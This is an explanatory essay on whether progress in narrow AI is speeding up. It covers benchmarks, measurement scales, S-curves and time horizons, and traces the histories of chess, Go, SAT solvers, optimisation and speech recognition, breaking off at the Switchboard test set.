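# Is progress in narrow AI speeding up, and how do solved AI problems become ordinary engineering?

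## What would it mean for narrow AI to be speeding up?

Narrow AI is software that does one kind of task, such as playing chess, transcribing speech, finding faces in a photograph or planning a car's route. A general-purpose model is a single trained system that does many kinds of task on request. The large language models behind chatbots are the familiar example, since the same model can translate a letter and find the mistake in a spreadsheet formula. "Narrow" describes the system rather than the task, so a general-purpose model doesn't count as narrow AI when it transcribes a meeting. Because both kinds of system can do the same task, it is hard to count what each has achieved.

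People have long wondered whether machines now gain such abilities faster than they used to. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, about machines that might outdo people in almost every kind of thinking, opens with the history of economic growth and of AI as background to the question of what comes next. In *Superintelligence Reading Group*, a guide for people reading the book together on the forum LessWrong, KatjaGrace (2014) suggested that keen readers study progress in AI in more detail and what can be inferred from it. Grace (2013) had already begun this work in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, which gathered measurements of how fast software had improved at chess, scheduling, factoring large numbers and other problems, and reported that it was often hard to tell whether progress was speeding up or slowing down.

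### Scores, baselines and worn-out tests

Researchers measure an ability with a benchmark, a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, so that they can compare systems built years apart. The usual score for speech recognition is the word error rate, which is the number of words the recogniser substitutes, drops or adds, divided by the number of words spoken. If someone says "meet me at noon" and the software writes "meet me at new moon", it has added one word and got another wrong, so the error rate is two in four, or 50%. The usual score for image labelling is the top-5 error, the share of images for which the correct label is not among the system's five best guesses. Top-1 error counts only the best guess. For games, researchers use Elo ratings, in which a given difference between two players corresponds to a given chance of winning. A player rated 200 points higher should take about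 three quarters of the available game points.

A human baseline is the score that people get on the same benchmark under stated conditions. The conditions matter because one inattentive volunteer and two professionals who check each other's work will produce different "human levels" on the same recordings. KatjaGrace pointed out that "human level" can also mean matching a person at any price or matching them for what it costs to hire them, and a machine may reach these two points many years apart.

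The answers in a benchmark also contain mistakes and ambiguities, known as label noise. If three labels in every hundred are wrong, a system that labels every picture correctly will show an error of 3%, and one that shows an error of 1% has learned to reproduce some of the mistakes.

Eventually the best systems all score near the top of a benchmark and it no longer separates them, which is called saturation. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) count a benchmark as saturated when there is no statistically reliable difference among the leading models and their scores are close to the highest the benchmark seems to permit. When the leading models have similar but low scores, they call it stagnation, since a new method may still separate them. Reaching the human baseline is different from saturation, because two systems can both beat people and still differ clearly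 from each other.

Akhtar and colleagues grade how saturated a benchmark is by comparing the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the gap that chance alone could produce on a test of that size. They found that 29 of 60 language benchmarks were highly saturated, including about 43% of those less than two years old. To stop very large tests from dominating, they treat a test of 10,000 items as though it had 100. When they used the full size instead, the order of the benchmarks hardly changed, but only 18% kept the same grade on the five-grade scale, so I trust their ranking more than their count of highly saturated benchmarks.

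### Three things that can speed up

"Narrow AI is speeding up" can mean that scores on one fixed task are improving faster than before. It can also mean that AI takes less time to go from unusable to human level on a task (the crossing time), or that the number of tasks on which AI reaches human level each year (the arrival rate) is rising. Any of these can change without the others changing.

Scores on a fixed task are the easiest to follow because the test doesn't change. They may rise faster because researchers have become more inventive, or simply because they have bought more computers. Algorithmic progress is the part of a gain that comes from better methods, which produce better results from the same amount of computing. Grace estimated it by subtracting what faster hardware would have contributed from the overall improvement.

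Crossing time, which is how long a task takes to reach human level, is easy to confuse with arrival rate, which is how often tasks reach it. In an invented example, researchers take up a new task every four years, in 2000, 2004, 2008 and 2012, and each task takes sixteen years to reach human level. The arrivals come in 2016, 2020, 2024 and 2028, and nothing is speeding up. If the crossing times instead shrink from sixteen years to fourteen, twelve and ten, the arrivals come in 2016, 2018, 2020 and 2022, twice as often as before, although researchers take up tasks at the same rate. If later tasks then all take ten years, the arrivals fall back to one every four years. A burst of arrivals can therefore end without any task becoming slower to solve. The arrival rate can also rise while every crossing time stays at sixteen years, if more laboratories take up more tasks.

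Counting arrivals also requires deciding what counts as one task. Speech recognition might be a single task or a dozen (one careful speaker at a desk, two friends on a bad telephone line, a child, a noisy kitchen). Grace noted that it is easier to measure voice recognition in particular circumstances than to measure the range of circumstances in which it works, weighted by how often people would want to use it in each. She concluded that well-defined measures will tend to overstate the progress people care about. She also warned that the problems people write about may be those with unusually fast or slow progress. A contest announced in advance is therefore better evidence than a success story picked out afterwards.

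General-purpose models complicate the count further. One release may bring a dozen tasks to human level in a day, even though no engineer worked on most of them. This increases the number of tasks machines can do. Whether it is a speed-up in narrow AI depends on whether one counts tasks or the systems built for them, because general-purpose models can improve faster while work on specialised systems continues at the same pace or stops.

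The AI effect is the tendency to stop calling an ability "AI" or "intelligent" once machines have it. A participant in KatjaGrace's group quoted the version that Bostrom's book credits to John McCarthy, who named the field: "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore." A list of achievements based on what people call AI today will leave out older successes, making it seem that more is happening now than in the past.

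### The same record on several scales

Progress in narrow AI is speeding up if its rate is rising on some stated scale. A chess program that gains 50 Elo points every year is progressing steadily, and it accelerates only if the yearly gain grows. Exponential growth can count as either steady or accelerating, depending on the scale. A quantity that doubles every seven months is accelerating on an ordinary scale, because it grows by larger and larger amounts. On a logarithmic scale, where every doubling takes up the same distance, it rises in a straight line and would accelerate only if its doubling time shrank, say from seven months to four.

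The scale alone can determine whether progress counts as speeding up. Suppose researchers test a speech recogniser every five years on the same recordings.

| Year | Word error rate | Fall in points | Proportional fall | Words spoken per error | Chance of a faultless 20-word sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | – | – | 2.5 | 0.004% |
| 5 | 20% | 20 | half | 5 | 1.2% |
| 10 | 10% | 10 | half | 10 | 12% |
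| 15 | 5% | 5 | half | 20 | 36% |

The last column comes from multiplying probabilities. If the recogniser gets each word right with probability 0.6, and its errors are independent of one another, then it gets twenty in a row right with probability 0.6 multiplied by itself twenty times, which is about 0.00004, or 0.004%. (Real errors cluster around a slammed door or an unfamiliar accent. At the same word error rate, clustering leaves more sentences untouched, so these figures are on the low side.)

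Whether this recogniser's progress is slowing down, holding steady or speeding up depends on the measure. Progress is slowing in percentage points, since the error rate falls by 20, then 10, then 5. It is steady in proportional terms, because the error rate halves each time. But the share of sentences it transcribes without a mistake rises by roughly 1, 11 and 24 points, so by that measure progress is speeding up.

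Which column to use depends on what one wants to know. A typist who corrects transcripts by hand cares about the fall in percentage points. She makes 400 corrections per thousand words at the start, then 200, 100 and 50, so each new version saves her less work than the one before. Someone who dictates messages and sends them without looking cares about faultless sentences. The product was useless to him for ten years and then became good fairly quickly. For a researcher who wants to compare speech with image labelling, or to ask whether methods are still improving as fast as they did, the proportional fall is usually best because it depends less on each task's starting error rate.

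Any of these scales can be made to show a different trend. If the error halves twice more, to 2.5% and then 1.25%, the chance of a faultless sentence rises to 60% and then 78%. The gains are now 24 and 17 points, so the column that was accelerating has begun to slow, only because it cannot pass 100%. Measured as ratios, the gains in the same column shrink from the start. The chance of a faultless sentence rises about three-hundredfold in the first five years, tenfold in the next five and threefold in the five after that.

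Grace made the strong claim that progress that slows by one measure always accelerates by another. Her example is a chess program that keeps doubling in speed. The number of positions it examines grows exponentially, its Elo rating rises linearly, and the number of moves it looks ahead grows only logarithmically. She also observed that machine translation seemed to have slowed in percentage accuracy, but that a point gained at around 90% arguably adds much more usefulness than one gained at around 30%.

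I think the question of acceleration can still have an answer, but anyone who claims a speed-up should give a reason for the scale they use, preferably one they could have given before seeing the numbers. Grace offers such a reason for one purpose: someone predicting whether a process of self-improvement would feed on itself should measure its output in the same terms as its input.

A more recent scale, the time horizon, is meant to avoid the ceiling altogether and to use units anybody can grasp. It measures the length of a task by how long a skilled human takes to do it. Models succeed less often as tasks get longer, and a model's time horizon is the length at which its success rate falls to a stated level, usually 50%. To estimate it, METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, times software engineers on a set of tasks and runs each general-purpose model on the same tasks several times. The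 50% horizon for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, is about four minutes.

Equal steps in human time may not be equal steps in difficulty for a machine. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. METR's method assumes that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the curve from the data and found it nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Their curve also predicted results held out of the fitting better than the straight line did, which is a good reason to take the flat stretch seriously. If the difficulty of the tasks models could do rose steadily, their time horizons would rise quickly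 across that stretch and then appear to slow down, and a reader of the chart might mistake either part for a change in the pace of progress.

### Ceilings, S-curves and where the line starts

Any score that runs from 0 to 100% must flatten eventually, however fast the systems behind it improve. Grace summed up several decades of machine learning as "steeply diminishing progress in percentage accuracy". That finding alone doesn't show whether researchers were running out of ideas or scores were just getting close to 100%.

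Scores tend to trace an S over time: almost level while the test is too hard for anyone, steep in the middle, and almost level again once it is too easy. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give this shape a simple formula:

score = σ(α(*C* − *D*)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α, which reflects how widely the items vary in difficulty, sets how steep the middle of the S is. When capability equals difficulty, the score is 50%. In practice the S may not run all the way from 0% to 100%, because guessing earns 25% on a test with four options per question and errors in the answer key keep the maximum score below 100%.

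If α is 1 and capability rises by one unit a year, from three units below the benchmark's difficulty to three above it, the yearly scores are about 5, 12, 27, 50, 73, 88 and 95%. The gains are 7, 15 and 23 points up to the middle year, then 23, 15 and 7 points after it. Someone who saw only the first half would conclude that progress was accelerating, and someone who saw only the second half would conclude that it was slowing, even though capability rose at a constant rate throughout.

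Ho and colleagues address this problem by estimating capability from benchmark scores. Because many models have taken several of the same benchmarks, a statistical fit can place 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale, so that a new and harder test takes over where an old one saturates. The shared scale also guards against mistaking a quick succession of saturated benchmarks for acceleration, when the newer tests may not have been much harder than the older ones. The method assumes that one number can describe a model's ability. The researchers say this is not true, although a single number predicts most scores fairly well.

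On a scale like this, acceleration means that the line of capability against time bends upwards. To look for a bend, Ho and colleagues fit two straight segments to the data, estimate the date where they join, and compare the slopes. They first tested the method on artificial data. It usually detected a doubling of the pace within two or three months at moderate levels of noise, but it also gave false positives an average of 38% of the time when the pace was constant. A change in the rate is much harder to establish than the rate itself, and one apparent bend in a short, noisy series is weak evidence of acceleration.

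The choice of dates matters even when the scale is a good one. Ho and colleagues found that a straight line drawn through the leading models up to September 2024 would have slightly underestimated progress over the following year. The likely cause is the spread of reasoning models, which companies train to work through a problem in steps before answering. The researchers deliberately chose about the most pessimistic date available, right when those models were introduced. Anyone with a point to make can also choose dates to suit it, because progress looks faster in a series that starts just before a breakthrough than in one that ends just before it.

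The choice of curve also affects the answer. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fits an S-curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models released between February 2019 and November 2025, where METR had fitted an exponential. Time horizons have no built-in ceiling, so an S-curve here would reflect the models rather than a limit of the test. The fitted curve is steepest on 6 June 2025, which would mean that the fastest growth has already passed. It also fits the data more closely than the exponential, with an average squared error of about 27 against 340.

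That comparison is less impressive than it looks, again because of the scale. Ge and colleagues fitted the horizons themselves, while METR fitted their logarithms, and Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two errors are not directly comparable. Squared error on the raw horizons depends almost entirely on the few recent models with long horizons, so a miss of a few seconds on a model from 2019 barely affects it. On a logarithmic scale, a prediction that is off by half counts the same in any year. Ge and colleagues claim only that data alone cannot rule out either curve, not that theirs is better.

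Their argument also covers how S-curves combine. Suppose that each new technique follows its own S-curve, and that the techniques multiply each other's effects, as training a model to reason multiplies the value of a strong underlying model. While one technique flattens, the next is improving steeply. Ge and colleagues prove that, in a simplified version of this setup, the product keeps growing roughly exponentially until the last technique has passed its steepest point, and then levels off. If progress works this way, a long trend has been smooth because breakthroughs happened to arrive in time, and extending it assumes that they will keep doing so.

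So far that bet has held up on this measure. The chart that Nguyen and Fithian reproduce from METR's data runs to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that METR added in May 2026. Horizons in the chart were still rising exponentially eleven months after growth should have begun to slow under the S-curve.

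## How steadily did the older problems improve, such as chess, logic and scheduling?

METR's chart spans seven years. Chess programs have had ratings for more than sixty years, and records for programs that solve logic problems or draw up timetables go back about thirty. Most of this work came before machine learning, in which systems learn from examples, dominated the field. The choice of start date matters less over such long periods, although the older records have gaps and places where different sets of data don't join neatly.

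### How a chess program chooses a move

A traditional chess program looks ahead through possible moves and replies, which is called search. It scores the positions it reaches with an evaluation function, a formula that might, for example, add up the value of each side's pieces and subtract points for an exposed king. The program then picks the move that leads to the best score if the opponent always makes the most damaging reply.

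Deeper search makes up for a crude evaluation. A program that only counts pieces won't detect that a queen is about to be captured unless it looks one move further. But searching deeper takes much more computation. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, point out that if each player had ten possible moves, a program would have 10,000 positions to evaluate after four turns and a million after six. Alpha-beta search avoids much of this work by rejecting a move as soon as it finds one sufficiently strong reply.

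Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, worked this way on a very large scale. According to the Internet Chess Club (2025), it had 256 specialised chess chips and could evaluate 200 million positions a second when it first played the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in February 1996. It won the opening game but lost the match 4–2. An improved version won the rematch in May 1997.

The design also explains why a chess program gains Elo points steadily as its speed keeps doubling. According to two older estimates that Grace collected, a sixfold increase in speed lets a program search one level deeper, and each extra level added about 200 Elo points to a 1970s program called Belle at ratings between 1,400 and 2,000. Together, these estimates imply a gain of about 257 points for every tenfold increase in speed. Above 2,000, each extra level added fewer points, so the yearly gains should have begun to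 shrink unless programmers also found better methods.

### Sixty years of chess ratings

In 1957, Alex Bernstein's program for an IBM mainframe played complete games of chess at a novice's level. Thompson and colleagues followed chess programs from that year to 2019 and found that ratings rose by an average of 37.6 points a year. By July 2021, Stockfish, a free program developed by volunteers, had a rating of 3,547, which is 665 points above the highest rating any human has reached (Magnus Carlsen's 2,882, in 2014). With a gap that large, the weaker player should take about 2% of the available points.

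In Grace's sources, chess programs' ratings rose by roughly 40 points a year from 1960 to 1994, and the rating of the leading program on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list rose by 50 points a year from 1985 to 2007. The difference is weak evidence of acceleration, because the two series overlap and different people compiled them. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* follows the Swedish list from 1984 to 2018 and reports one notable jump, in 2008, equal to about four years of progress at the usual rate.

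Even that jump was partly due to a change in hardware. The Swedish association moved to faster computers, which added an average of 120 points to the ratings, just as a much stronger program, Rybka 3, took the lead. Other lists that kept the same hardware also show a jump, so some of the improvement was real. Grace found no progress in the following years, up to 2013, but chess programs improved after that. On an independent list that holds hardware constant, the Stockfish of 2021 (version 13) is rated 379 points above the Stockfish of 2013 (version 3).

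There is better evidence of a slowdown since then. In the developers' matches between versions, Stockfish gained 631 points from version 3 to version 13, or 79 a year. They report gains of up to 50 points for Stockfish 16, 46 for Stockfish 17, 46 for Stockfish 18 and 44 for Stockfish 19, the 2026 release. These total 186 points in the roughly four years since version 15 came out in 2022, or about 45 a year. Matches between versions of one program exaggerate its gains, as the gap between 631 and 379 shows, but they do so in both periods.

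The earlier period also included an unusual change, when Stockfish's developers added a neural network in 2020 to evaluate positions while keeping the alpha-beta search. Stockfish 16.1 later dropped the handwritten evaluation. The Elo scale may also account for some of the recent slowdown. Very strong programs draw most of their games against each other, and a match full of draws can't produce a large rating gap.

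### The promises of the 1950s and the Lighthill report

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. A line that starts at about 1,200 rating points in 1957 and rises by 37.6 a year reaches 2,800, roughly Kasparov's level, in 1999. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, two years earlier. Simon and Newell were right that programs would reach that level, but it took about four times as long as they predicted. In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, a claim that no measurements available at the time could have supported.

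Britain's Science Research Council commissioned the mathematician James Lighthill to assess AI research. In *Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey* (1973), he concluded that no part of the field had produced the major impact its researchers had promised. One of his examples was chess, where the best programs still played only like experienced amateurs after some twenty-five years of work. His main technical objection was that possibilities multiply with every step ahead, a problem known as the "combinatorial explosion", so a method that works on a toy problem fails on a realistic one.

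Lighthill described the programs accurately. The same line puts the best programs of 1973 at about 1,800, the level of a good club player, which fell short of the 1958 prediction but was normal for the trend. He was also right about the combinatorial explosion. In Thompson and colleagues' data, a gain of 242 points goes with ten times as much computing. But the computing available to chess programmers was growing exponentially, so ratings rose steadily. Britain cut its funding for AI after the report. Chess ratings show no matching dip, although the early record is thin, and Thompson and colleagues had computing figures for only 31 programs over the whole period.

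### Go bends, and weather forecasts don't

Grace found that Go programs had improved by about one stone a year for three decades. A stone is the unit of handicap used to make a game even between players of different strengths. Progress varied from year to year. In one annual challenge against young human players, the record handicap fell from seventeen stones to thirteen in a single year, but at another point it didn't change for three years.

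Thompson and colleagues put the long-run average improvement of Go programs at 84 Elo points a year. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat a professional without a handicap in 2015 and beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, in 2016. In 2017 its successor, AlphaGo Zero, reached a rating of 5,135, compared with 3,800 for the human champion. That margin alone would take sixteen years at 84 points a year, and DeepMind achieved it about two years after its first win over a professional. Ratings so far above any human opponent are only loosely comparable with ordinary ones, but no plausible correction would make the progress look steady.

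AlphaGo combined a new method, neural networks trained to evaluate positions and suggest moves, with far more computing power than earlier Go programs used. Thompson and colleagues estimate that it had at least 7,500 times the computing power of Deep Blue. But differences in computing power account for only 49% of the variation in the strength of Go programs since 1990, compared with 88% in chess.

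The same researchers looked at three fields outside games. The average error in American three-day temperature forecasts fell from 5.8 degrees Fahrenheit in 1972 to 3.0 in 2017, and each tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a drop of a third of a degree. Forecasts improved steadily, while the computing power used to make them grew much faster, by 48% a year. The researchers found a similar pattern for protein structures and oil drilling, but with much less evidence. They had only five protein models and one oil company, having excluded three other companies because their data were poor or scanty.

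### Logic problems

The Boolean satisfiability problem, or SAT, asks whether a set of conditions can all be true at once. In a very small example, a host must seat either Ann or Bob at the top table, but not both, and can seat Bob there only if Cat sits there too. A problem with a hundred yes-or-no choices has more than 10³⁰ possible combinations. Engineers use SAT solvers to check chip designs, and few of them would now describe the work as AI.

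Until the 1990s, the leading solvers made one choice at a time and backtracked when they reached a contradiction. *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) describes how newer solvers work out which of their choices clash and add a rule that forbids that combination for the rest of the search. One such rule can prevent thousands of other dead ends.

One problem that Grace cites took 1,805 seconds to solve in 1994, a tenth of a second in 1996 and a hundredth of a second in 2001. It is among the examples that a SAT researcher picked afterwards to show how fast solvers had improved. Competitions, whose organisers choose the problems without knowing the results, show much slower gains. Grace's summary puts them at 5–15% a year, though her tables for the competitions of 2007, 2009 and 2011 mostly show faster gains. Solving times fell by 19% a year on industrial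 and handcrafted problems, and on random problems by 12% a year at the easier end of the range and 29% at the harder end. On the industrial and handcrafted problems, they fell by 13% a year from 2007 to 2009 and 36% a year from 2009 to 2011. This is weak evidence of acceleration, because it covers only two intervals and the computer changed in the second.

Fichte and colleagues ran solvers from many years on the same 200 problems, and their results suggest that progress slowed. On a 2019 computer, a leading solver from 2003 solved 93 of the problems, one from 2008 solved 178 and the best from 2019 solved 195. That last score is close to the maximum, but the pattern was similar on a 1999 computer, where the 2008 solver solved only 84 and the best later solver 106. However, the problems came from competitions held in 2009 and 2012, and the researchers left out newer collections with problems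 too large for the 1999 computer, on which solvers may have kept improving.

### Scheduling and other optimisation

Assigning nurses to shifts or aircraft to routes is often a mixed-integer programming problem, which means finding the best plan when some quantities must be whole numbers. To measure progress, Grace first tried the University of Nottingham's collection of staff-scheduling problems. It covered 48 problems and 16 algorithms over nine years, but results for most combinations were missing and the hardware varied, so we can't tell from it whether progress sped up.

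Progress in commercial solvers is better documented, because researchers can run successive versions on the same computer. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) reports that the solvers doubled in speed every 13 months for 21 years on 1,892 mixed-integer problems. The gains varied from release to release. *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023) describes one new version that was almost ten times faster than the last, after its programmers added a backlog of known theory, including a technique the mathematician Ralph Gomory had published in the late 1950s.

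Grace warned that people cite mixed-integer programming as an example because it improved so much. Linear programming, the simpler case without the whole-number requirement, supports her warning. According to a lecture she cites by Robert Bixby, who helped create two of the leading solvers, methods for one type of linear problem had become 3,300 times faster by 2004 but hardly improved between 2004 and 2011. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) gives a ninefold gain for linear programming from 1998 to 2018, or a doubling about every six years.

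In factoring large numbers, another of Grace's six domains, the record grew by a steady 5.5 digits a year, to 222 digits. The computing time needed to set a record also rose about ten-thousandfold, so she could not tell how much of the gain came from better methods.

### Faster computers or better methods?

Grace concluded that better methods had contributed 50–100% as much as better hardware, or between a third and a half of the total gain, in the areas where she could separate the two. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* (2017) repeats her estimate "with low confidence". Some of the data came from interested parties, including the physics simulation data, which came from a document arguing for more spending in that field.

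In mixed-integer programming, better methods and faster hardware appear to have contributed about equally. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015) cites a 780,000-fold speed-up from methods between 1991 and 2015 and a 570,000-fold speed-up from hardware between 1993 and 2015. Multiplied together, these would reduce a 14,000-year calculation to one second.

Thompson and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in chess to computing, because it accounts for 88% of the variation in ratings. But methods improved over the same decades, and an analysis that includes only computing will attribute to it the effects of anything else that was rising at the time. They reply that engineers in these fields have run experiments in which more computing improved results, and that institutions wouldn't have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on computing if it didn't help. This is good evidence that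 computing helps, but it doesn't show how much of the rise in ratings would have happened with the programs of 1957.

Giving an old program more computing is a more direct test. With eight times as much computing, about what eight years of better processors would provide, Stockfish 3 closes the gap with Stockfish 13 by 189 points. This is half of the 379-point gap on the independent list, or 30% of the 631-point gap in the developers' matches, so better methods account for 50–70% of the gap. The old version needs about 32 times as much computing as the new one to match it. These results come from games of thirty seconds or less and might differ in longer ones.

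Over a longer period, the answer depends on which change comes first. Rebel 6, a leading program of the mid-1990s, had a rating of 2,415 on a computer of its day. A modern machine about 200 times as fast raises it to about 2,689, while Stockfish 13 on similar hardware reaches 3,630. Counted this way, hardware supplied 274 of the 1,215 points, or 23%. But Thompson and colleagues also cite a finding that a modern program would have played at Kasparov's level, around 2,800, on an ordinary 1994 computer. If the program changes first and the computer second, hardware supplies some 830 points, or about two thirds. (Human and computer ratings don't match exactly, so the second figure is rough.)

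Fichte and colleagues' experiment with SAT solvers shows why. They compared three old solvers with three new ones on a 1999 computer and a 2019 computer. The average numbers of problems solved, out of 200, were:

| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Solvers from 1996–2003 | 53 | 80 |
| Solvers from 2016–2019 | 94 | 191 |

The new computer helped the old solvers solve 27 more problems and the new solvers 97 more. Replacing the old solvers with new ones on the old computer added 41. Making both changes added 138, and about half of that gain came only from combining them. Programmers had designed the newer solvers for fast machines with plenty of memory, and the 2019 competition winner did worse on the 1999 computer than the best old solver did on the 2019 computer. Fichte and colleagues conclude that methods mattered at least as much as hardware. Their table supports that, but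 it also shows that any single percentage, including Grace's and the 88% for chess, depends on how one divides a gain that needed both.

### Are algorithms running out of room?

Chess and SAT are famous partly because progress on them went well, which makes them a biased sample. Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, tried to avoid this bias by including every problem that any of 57 textbooks treated as important. They found 113 families of algorithms, where a family is the set of methods for one problem, and traced their history through 1,137 research papers.

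Their measure is the number of steps an algorithm needs in the worst case as its input grows. A simple method takes about *n*² steps to sort a list of *n* names, and a better one takes about *n* log *n*. The better method is about 100 times faster for a thousand names and about 50,000 times faster for a million. Better algorithms therefore matter more on large problems. Algorithms improved faster than computer hardware in 18% of families for inputs of a thousand items, 30% for a million and 43% for a billion.

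Nearly half of the algorithm families hardly improved, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year on average, usually because someone replaced a method whose running time grew exponentially. Progress within a family also came in rare, large steps. For the problem of building the most efficient kind of search tree, researchers went from exponential time to *n*³ and then to *n* log *n* in 1971 alone, and nobody has found a better exact method since.

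In the 1970s researchers opened up 23 new algorithm families and improved 34% of those already known, but both rates later fell. Sherry and Thompson suggest that the easy ideas may have run out, that some algorithms may have already reached a mathematical limit, or that researchers may have turned to approximate methods, which give a good answer quickly without guaranteeing the best one. They note, though, that slow progress on exact methods could have caused the switch.

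Limits and exhaustion explain why known families stopped improving, but not as well why fewer new families appeared, since a new problem starts with all its easy ideas unused. Textbooks may be part of the reason, because their authors take time to decide that a recent problem deserves a chapter. The optimisation record supports the explanation that effort shifted, though in a slightly different way. SAT and mixed-integer solvers still give exact answers, but their designers stopped trying to improve the worst case and worked on the problems that customers actually had. Sherry and Thompson's measure cannot capture that progress. The tenfold gain from old theory also shows that practical software can keep improving for decades after theoretical discoveries slow down.

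### Which problems sped up?

Only Go clearly accelerated. On the scale that researchers in each field normally use, the directions are:

| Problem | Scale | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Elo points | Steady from 1957 to about 2020, probably slower since |
| Go | Elo points | Steady but jumpy until the early 2010s, then much faster |
| Weather | Degrees of error | Steady |
| SAT | Problems solved, or time taken | Fast from the mid-1990s to about 2008, then probably slower |
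| Mixed-integer programming | Doublings of speed | Steady |
| Linear programming | Doublings of speed | Slower after about 2004 |
| Factoring | Digits | Steady |
| Textbook algorithms | Discoveries per decade | Slower since the 1970s |
| Staff scheduling | Best score | Too little data |

Steady progress in most of these fields took steadily growing effort, not just more computing power. Volunteers for the chess program Stockfish test each proposed change in thousands of games, and *Estimating Idea Production* uses the number of tests as a measure of research effort. The number of tests grew by 23% a year, while the program's efficiency, meaning the strength it gets from a given amount of computing, grew by 55% a year. The paper fits a model in which every improvement makes the next one harder to find. In the long run, efficiency in this model grows about 0.8 times as fast as effort, so Stockfish's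 55% would fall to about 19% a year if testing kept growing at the same rate. The researchers say that their evidence for a link between testing and progress is weaker than they would like.

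## How fast has speech recognition improved?

Speech recognition researchers need recordings with accurate transcripts as well as computers, whereas Stockfish's volunteers can test their ideas with computers alone. Much of the progress in speech recognition has come from having more of these recordings. Work in the field goes back about as far as work on computer chess. In 1952, engineers at Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, built a machine that recognised spoken digits.

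### From stored patterns to trained networks

The 1952 machine used template matching. It tracked how the main resonances of the voice moved during a word and compared the trace with a stored pattern for each of the ten digits. It got nearly every digit right if engineers had tuned it to the speaker's voice and he paused between digits. It was unreliable with other voices and longer lists of words, because people don't say a word the same way twice. Later programs stretched or squeezed a recording in time until it fitted a template, which corrected for differences in speaking speed but not for other differences between voices.

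John Pierce, who directed communications research at Bell Labs, attacked speech recognition research in a 1969 letter to an acoustics journal, which Furui (2015) summarises in an article of the same title, *Whither Speech Recognition?*. Pierce thought that general-purpose speech recognition was a long way off and that special-purpose systems could do very little. He argued that people hear only a small part of what others say and fill in the rest from what they know, which is why a native English speaker can follow a conversation on a noisy train that a fluent foreigner can't. He concluded that a machine that could transcribe anyone would need a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of the language. He also called the research a deception and a waste of money. Bell Labs stopped its work on speech recognition and resumed it only some years later, when a researcher named Itakura arrived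 from the Japanese telephone company NTT.

The US Defense Department's research agency, ARPA, took the opposite view. From 1971 to 1976 it paid several groups to build systems that could handle connected sentences from a 1,000-word vocabulary and get the meaning wrong less than 10% of the time. Harpy, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, met the target. Its builders combined 1,011 words, their pronunciations and a small grammar into one large network in which every path was a permitted sentence. Harpy searched for the path that best fitted the sound, dropping unpromising ones as it went. This solved the problem of finding words that run together without pauses. It also crudely supplied the context that Pierce thought essential, by ruling out most of the sentences a person might say.

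In the same decade James Baker at Carnegie Mellon and Frederick Jelinek's group at IBM began to replace hand-built patterns and grammars with probabilities estimated from data. Given a sound *A*, their kind of recogniser looks for the word sequence *W* that makes this product largest:

P(*A* | *W*) × P(*W*)

The first factor is the probability that someone who says those words will produce that sound. It comes from a hidden Markov model, which treats a word as a chain of short stages that the program can't observe directly. Each stage has some probability of producing each kind of sound, and some probability of lasting another hundredth of a second, so a slow speaker stays in each stage for longer. The second factor comes from a language model, which estimates how likely the words are regardless of the sound. "Two tickets" and "too tickets" sound identical, so the first factor is the same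 for both, but the second is much higher for "two tickets".

Speakers no longer had to keep to a fixed grammar, and researchers could improve a system by giving it more recordings and more text. The agency, by then called DARPA, paid for a series of increasingly difficult tests. The first used a small vocabulary and a controlled grammar, and later ones used newspaper articles read aloud, then news broadcasts, and finally telephone conversations (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016, *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*).

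Until about 2010, most systems described the sounds of each stage with a separately fitted mixture of bell curves, so they had little data to learn from for rare stages. A deep neural network passes the sound through many layers of simple trained units and scores all the stages together, so data from one stage can help it recognize others. In *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System*, Saon, Kuo and colleagues (2015) used 32,000 stages with neural networks, though they had seen no benefit from more than about 10,000 with bell curves.

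Better use of context also made the same IBM system more accurate. With its treatment of sound unchanged, larger and better language models cut its error rate on telephone conversations from 9.3% to 8.0%. Pierce was right that a recogniser needs to guess from its knowledge of the language, but that knowledge was easier to get than he expected, since a good part of it was available from statistics on a few hundred million words of text.

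Newer systems are mostly end-to-end models, in which a single network turns sound into text without a separate pronunciation dictionary or hidden Markov model. Their main improvement was to make recognition less fragile. *Speech Trends and Predictions, or Do We Need Text?* (Price, 1998) described recognisers that did reasonably well with careful speakers in quiet rooms but could get much worse with a little noise or some unfamiliar vocabulary. Developers reduced this fragility by training on a far wider range of speech. IBM's 2015 system learned from about 2,000 hours of telephone calls. OpenAI trained Whisper, released in 2022, on 680,000 hours of audio from the internet, and Alibaba's Qwen3-ASR learned from 40 million hours.

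### The Switchboard series

Switchboard is speech recognition's closest equivalent to a chess rating list for tracking progress. It is a collection of telephone conversations in which two strangers discuss a set topic. The usual test, which dates from 2000, contains about two hours of speech by 40 people, or 21,400 words.

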